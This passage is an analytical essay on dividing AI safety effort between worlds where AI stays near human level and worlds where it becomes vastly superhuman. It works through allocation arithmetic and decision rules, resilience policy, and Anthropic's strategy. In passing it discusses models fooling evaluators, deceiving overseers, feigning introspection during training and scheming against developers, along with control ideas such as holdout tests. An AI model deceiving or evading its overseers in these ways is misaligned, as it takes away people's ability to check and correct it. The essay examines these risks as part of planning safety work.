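The best split is the one where the last dollar does as much good in one world as in the other. That happens when H/√x equals L/√(1 − x), or

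x / (1 − x) = (H / L)²

So the planner should divide effort in proportion to the squares of the leverage figures. In the two-world example, if humanity has a 5% chance of surviving a high ceiling, the figures are 0.0095 for the high-ceiling world and 0.0233 for the low-ceiling one. About 14% of effort should go to the high-ceiling world and 86% to the low-ceiling one. If the chance is 40%, the high-ceiling figure rises to 0.048, and the split becomes 81% and 19%.

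| Share of effort for the high-ceiling world | Benefit at 5% survival, compared with the best split | Benefit at 40% survival, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 44% |
| 14% | 100% | 74% |
| 50% | 92% | 94% |
| 81% | 74% | 100% |
| 100% | 38% | 90% |

A planner who can't decide whether the chance of survival is 5% or 40% could split the budget evenly and lose at most 8% of the possible benefit. Putting everything into low-ceiling work would be about as good if the chance is 5%, but would lose more than half of the benefit if it is 40%.

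The best split of effort depends on how fast returns diminish. If every doubling of effort adds the same amount, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, each world's share should be proportional to its leverage, so the high-ceiling world gets 29% of the effort at 5% survival and 67% at 40% survival. If returns hardly diminish, nearly all the effort should go to the world with more leverage.

For a while, each unit of effort can also achieve more than the one before. On the logistic curve, three units would raise survival under a high ceiling from 5% to 12.5%, then 28%, then 51%. This matters for large budgets because the leverage figures describe only a small amount of extra effort. With a 20% credence in a high ceiling, one unit reduces the total risk by about 1.5 percentage points in either world. Three units reduce it by 9.3 points in the high-ceiling world but by 2.3 in the low-ceiling world, which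 contributes only 2.4 points of risk before any effort is added.

So a field large enough to greatly change the odds might do best to concentrate on high-ceiling worlds, even if a small donor should concentrate on low-ceiling ones. Nobody has measured which curve fits AI safety or how much effort the field can supply.

### What one person should do

Where the next person to join the field can do the most good depends on how the field already divides its effort. Suppose returns grow with the square root of effort, the chance of survival under a high ceiling is 5%, and the field already spends 95% of its effort on low-ceiling work. The next person would do about 1.8 times as much good on high-ceiling work, even though the low-ceiling world has 71% of the leverage. If the field divided its effort evenly, the next person would do about 2.5 times as much good on low-ceiling work.

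Toby Ord recommended a similar division of labour for AI timelines when he spoke to Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, but that individuals can specialise. If a project takes five years, the chance that AI arrives before it is finished might cut its expected value by a fifth or a half. That matters little if the project would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternatives. The same reasoning applies to ceilings. If low-ceiling work has 2.5 times the leverage, someone who would be three times as productive at high-ceiling work should still choose high-ceiling work.

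It is hard to know what the rest of the field is doing. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord wrote that people already working on AI risk hedge strongly against AI arriving early and may even be betting on it, though he wasn't sure. A commenter disagreed, arguing that there was too much work on solving alignment, which is less likely to succeed if AI arrives soon, and too little on gaining time. Ord was considering which dates people had in mind, while the commenter was asking whether their work would succeed by then. Someone looking for neglected work on ceilings would similarly need to know which ceilings people have in mind and whether their work would succeed in those worlds.

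### Work that helps under either ceiling

Here is a rough ranking of kinds of safety work by how well they carry over between worlds, from best to worst.

| Kind of work | Use under a low ceiling | Use under a high ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, such as outside inspectors and treaties | Limit misuse and seizures of power | Help people slow down or stop in time |
| Security | Keeps criminals from stealing models | Has to withstand far stronger attackers, including AIs |
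| Evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) | Give fairly reliable warnings | Work until models can fool the testers |
| Interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) | Provides a second check on behaviour | May be the main check left, if the tools still work |
| Alignment theory | Adds little if ordinary training works | May be essential |

Institutions don't depend on any one technical method, but they can take years to build. Most security work carries over to higher levels of protection, since a company that wants to stop the best spy agencies also has to stop ordinary thieves. But a standard meant to stop the most capable attackers is not currently achievable and will probably require help from national security agencies, according to a report by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic (2026) cited the report when announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible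 Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

Evaluations already leave it unclear how risky some models are. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that they are low-risk. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, and laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Leike expects a harder problem once people can't understand what models are doing. In *Alignment is not solved*, he compares it to improving a score on a test you can't look at and don't fully trust.

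Alignment theory is the biggest gamble, because scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experiments. Physicists can't experiment on black holes, but they reason about them from theories that other experiments have confirmed many times. A theory of alignment might likewise have to start from experiments on today's models, and the results might not apply to vastly superhuman AI.

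Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued that work aimed at early AI usually transfers well to worlds where AI arrives late, and that the reverse is less true. Ord is more cautious. He is less keen on approaches that suit only today's conditions, because by 2035 AI might use different technology and other companies might lead. He also worries that if people predict early AI too confidently and it takes another decade, nobody will believe their later warnings.

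Work on ceilings may have a similar asymmetry. Safety methods for human-level AI would also help in a high-ceiling world while its AI is still at human level. Work that matters only for vastly superhuman AI, such as a plan for bargaining with a superintelligence, would never be useful under a low ceiling. But Shlegeris's example from cryptography shows that a method designed for the worst case can also work in easier ones. For example, a proof that a system will always obey a shutdown command would help under both ceilings.

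Suppose survival is at 5%, and one project is designed for the high-ceiling world while another helps only in the low-ceiling one. The first is better if it provides at least 59% of the second's benefit under a low ceiling. If the second also provides a fifth of the first project's benefit under a high ceiling, the threshold rises to about 67%. Proofs and institutions might plausibly reach that level, but methods for solving problems that only a superintelligence would cause probably wouldn't.

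### Can people choose the ceiling?

Wentworth argues for working on worlds where trial and error fails, but he treats whether it fails as fixed. One critic replied that people can partly decide this. They could test new models in secure simulations and prevent sudden jumps in capability. They could also keep some tests out of training entirely, so that those tests can still reveal problems that training has hidden. A model that needed many rounds of correction could get extra scrutiny, just as statisticians demand stronger evidence after trying many hypotheses.

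The critic thought at least one of these measures would very likely help a little. To the critic, solving alignment without experiments looked so hopeless that most of our chance of survival lay in making experiments safer, even in worlds where they would probably fail.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* imagines a company with a human-level AI that runs as thousands of copies and mostly accepts correction. Very careful researchers watch it closely and try to make it fully willing to accept correction. The essay gives a 25% chance that a jump in capability ruins the attempt, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal does. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

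That is a guess, but the calculation suggests working on the risk from confusion. Halving that risk would raise the chance of success from 11% to 24%, while halving the risk from a capability jump would raise it only to 13%.

Wentworth replied that training would reward the AI for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions, which may be easier than actually doing it. He thinks that when people can't measure something directly and use a substitute, they usually misunderstand what they are measuring. This is a strong objection to relying on behaviour alone. But researchers can partly check a model's inner workings, and we can't infer from Wentworth's general rule how often such checks would fail.

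If vastly superhuman AI is possible in principle, no research programme or treaty can change that, so planners can change the 20% credence in a high ceiling only by learning more. They can, however, influence how capable the AI that people build is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Nature determines the problem, including whether a given kind of training tends to produce AIs that scheme against their developers. We have much more control over how competently civilisation responds, including whether it can hold back from building AI that isn't yet safe.

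Suppose an agreement has a 10% chance of permanently keeping AI near the human level in a high-ceiling world, and that success would reduce the risk there from 95% to 3%, the same as in a low-ceiling world. At a 20% credence in a high ceiling, the agreement would lower total risk by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.92, or about 1.8 percentage points. That is about three-quarters of the risk that the low-ceiling world contributes to the total. The agreement would also make safety work designed for human-level AI useful in more worlds.

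But people can break a limit they set themselves. If an agreement had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because, under a moratorium, development wouldn't restart unless society decided there was a compelling case for it. He told Wiblin that a moratorium could set a maximum capability or limit how much capability grows each year, though he hasn't decided where the line should be. He admits that a moratorium might leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race if it ended. But the moratorium could also become normal over time. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, and he thinks this is mainly because most researchers don't want to.

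Other proposals would change only how quickly AI reaches a given level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that an extra year or two for alignment research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks reducing the risk that far would probably require an international agreement.

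### Choosing without probabilities

Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI risk involves *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and poker players can calculate it from the rules. AI forecasters have no comparable past events and no precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

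One rule that doesn't need probabilities is *minimax regret*. Suppose a planner can fund one of two projects, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe by these numbers of percentage points:

| | If the ceiling is high | If the ceiling is low |
|---|---|---|
| High-ceiling project | 0.6 | 0 |
| Low-ceiling project | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The *regret* of a choice is how much worse its result is than that of the best choice for the same world. The high-ceiling project's maximum regret is 0.2 points, if the ceiling is low. The low-ceiling project's maximum regret is 0.5 points, if the ceiling is high. The minimax regret rule is to pick the project with the smaller maximum regret, which here is the high-ceiling project.

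Under the expected-value rule, a planner with a 20% credence in a high ceiling would choose the low-ceiling project instead. The high-ceiling project is worth 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 points, and the low-ceiling project is worth 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18. The two rules agree only if the credence in a high ceiling is above about 29%.

In *robust decision-making*, analysts test plans against many possible worlds, look for a plan that does acceptably in nearly all of them, and revise it where it fails. If "acceptable" means a reduction of at least 0.1 points, the low-ceiling project passes in both worlds and the high-ceiling project fails in one. So robust decision-making and minimax regret can also lead to different choices.

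Minimax regret doesn't take probability into account, so it would select the high-ceiling project even if the chance of a high ceiling were one in a trillion. Adding an option that isn't selected can also change the result. Suppose a third project would reduce the risk by 0.7 points under a low ceiling and do nothing under a high one. The largest regrets would become 0.7 for the high-ceiling project, 0.5 for the original low-ceiling project and 0.6 for the new one, so the rule would now select the original low-ceiling project. Robust decision-making depends on an arbitrary standard for what is acceptable. If that standard were 0.2 points, neither of the original projects would meet it.

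A planner may not need either rule. If everyone's credence in a high ceiling is between 5% and 25%, expected value favours the low-ceiling project whoever is right. Disagreement affects the choice only if some people's credence is above 29% and others' is below it.

Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose a plan that minimises regret rather than one that maximises impact. He mainly means the emotion of regret. People avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but that doesn't make the project a bad bet. In decision theory, regret is only a measure of lost benefit, so someone could ignore the feeling and still use the minimax regret rule. But anyone who wants to maximise expected impact has to reject that rule whenever it leads to a different plan.

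### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions about AI are wrong. They recommend *resilience*, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and making it less likely that shocks cause harm at all. *AI as Normal Technology* sorts policies for resilience into four groups:

- **Strengthening society:** protecting democracy, the free press and fair labour markets.
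- **Building the capacity to respond:** funding research on risks, making developers more transparent and hiring technical experts in government.
- **Defences that help whatever happens:** early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who adopt AI.
- **Spreading AI and its oversight:** releasing open models, promoting competition and having several regulators rather than one.

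Narayanan and Kapoor say that the first three groups of policies would help regardless of how AI develops. The last would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is easier for some policies than others, since a government can merge its regulators later but can't recall an open model that thousands of people have copied.

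The opposite policy, *nonproliferation*, limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. It might help contain a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If every application relied on a few models, for example, one flaw could affect them all. So policies that spread or restrict powerful AI still require a choice between worlds, even if the first three groups do not.

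In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters who expect superintelligence reply that AI will start to improve itself within 2 to 10 years, and will then become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do will no longer matter. If the forecasters are right, spreading powerful AI widely could be very dangerous, but early warnings and expertise in government would still be useful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool, but argues that the policy conclusions may still be correct, because attackers will be using AI and defenders mustn't fall behind.

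In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends his view but now says explicitly that it could fail if there is a sudden break from past trends, for example because AI begins improving itself. Amodei thinks this self-improvement has already started, so the exception may soon matter. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It will study bottlenecks to AI's effects and the prospects for self-improvement. They want a broad range of defences, including alignment, and consider resilience the most neglected.

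### How Anthropic spreads its effort

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three scenarios for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and what the company would do in each.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | Anthropic's planned role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help with misuse and economic disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough work can prevent it | Find safe training methods and spread them |
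| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and help persuade the world to stop |

These scenarios concern difficulty rather than ceilings, though a high ceiling would probably make the hard ones more likely. Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, as the leverage argument suggests, but it didn't want to plan only for that scenario. It planned to develop safer training methods and better ways to measure safety. If the methods failed, their failure would be evidence for the pessimistic scenario, and the measurements could help convince other people of it.

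Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. It therefore said people should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario unless they have enough evidence that they aren't.

Anthropic's preparations for that scenario have weakened in one respect. Its earlier safety policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

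Anthropic had also expected clear capability thresholds to help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model had definitely crossed one, which left it with a weak case. That is a serious problem in the pessimistic scenario, where Anthropic's main job would be to convince everyone else.

By the autumn, Anthropic was putting more emphasis on slowing the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still opposes a general halt, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise would help only if the company recognised the evidence in time, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

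In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23, an outside critic, infers a much narrower strategy from the company's behaviour. CA23 thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and then plans to use its lead over competitors to pause and do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If that estimate is right, the pause would provide only a small part of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

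### Small improvements or insurance?

Carlsmith thinks extra effort should go towards raising civilisation's competence wherever that increases the expected value most. He considers this a better target than finding something that would keep humanity safe however hard the problem turns out to be. He calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probability of each possible version of the problem by the chance that civilisation copes with it, then adding up the results.

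Suppose the hardest tenth of possible problems are currently hopeless, and a research programme has a 0.5% chance of making all of them survivable. That programme would raise the overall chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points. Another programme that raised the chance of survival by one percentage point across half of the possible problems, all outside the hardest tenth, would add 0.5 points, ten times as much.

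Carlsmith focuses on three abilities that would be useful across many levels of difficulty. *Safety progress* is the ability to build more capable AI safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to tell how dangerous a system is before building or using it. *Capability restraint* is the ability to hold back when the danger is too great. AI could eventually do much of this work, and he argues that people should try very hard to use it that way.

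His approach allows work on the hardest problems. He finds it disturbingly plausible that alignment is extremely hard, and he dislikes how many plans seem to accept that everyone dies if it is. Risk evaluation and restraint could be especially valuable in that case, because they could help people avoid catastrophe even if nobody finds a way to make vastly superhuman AI safe.
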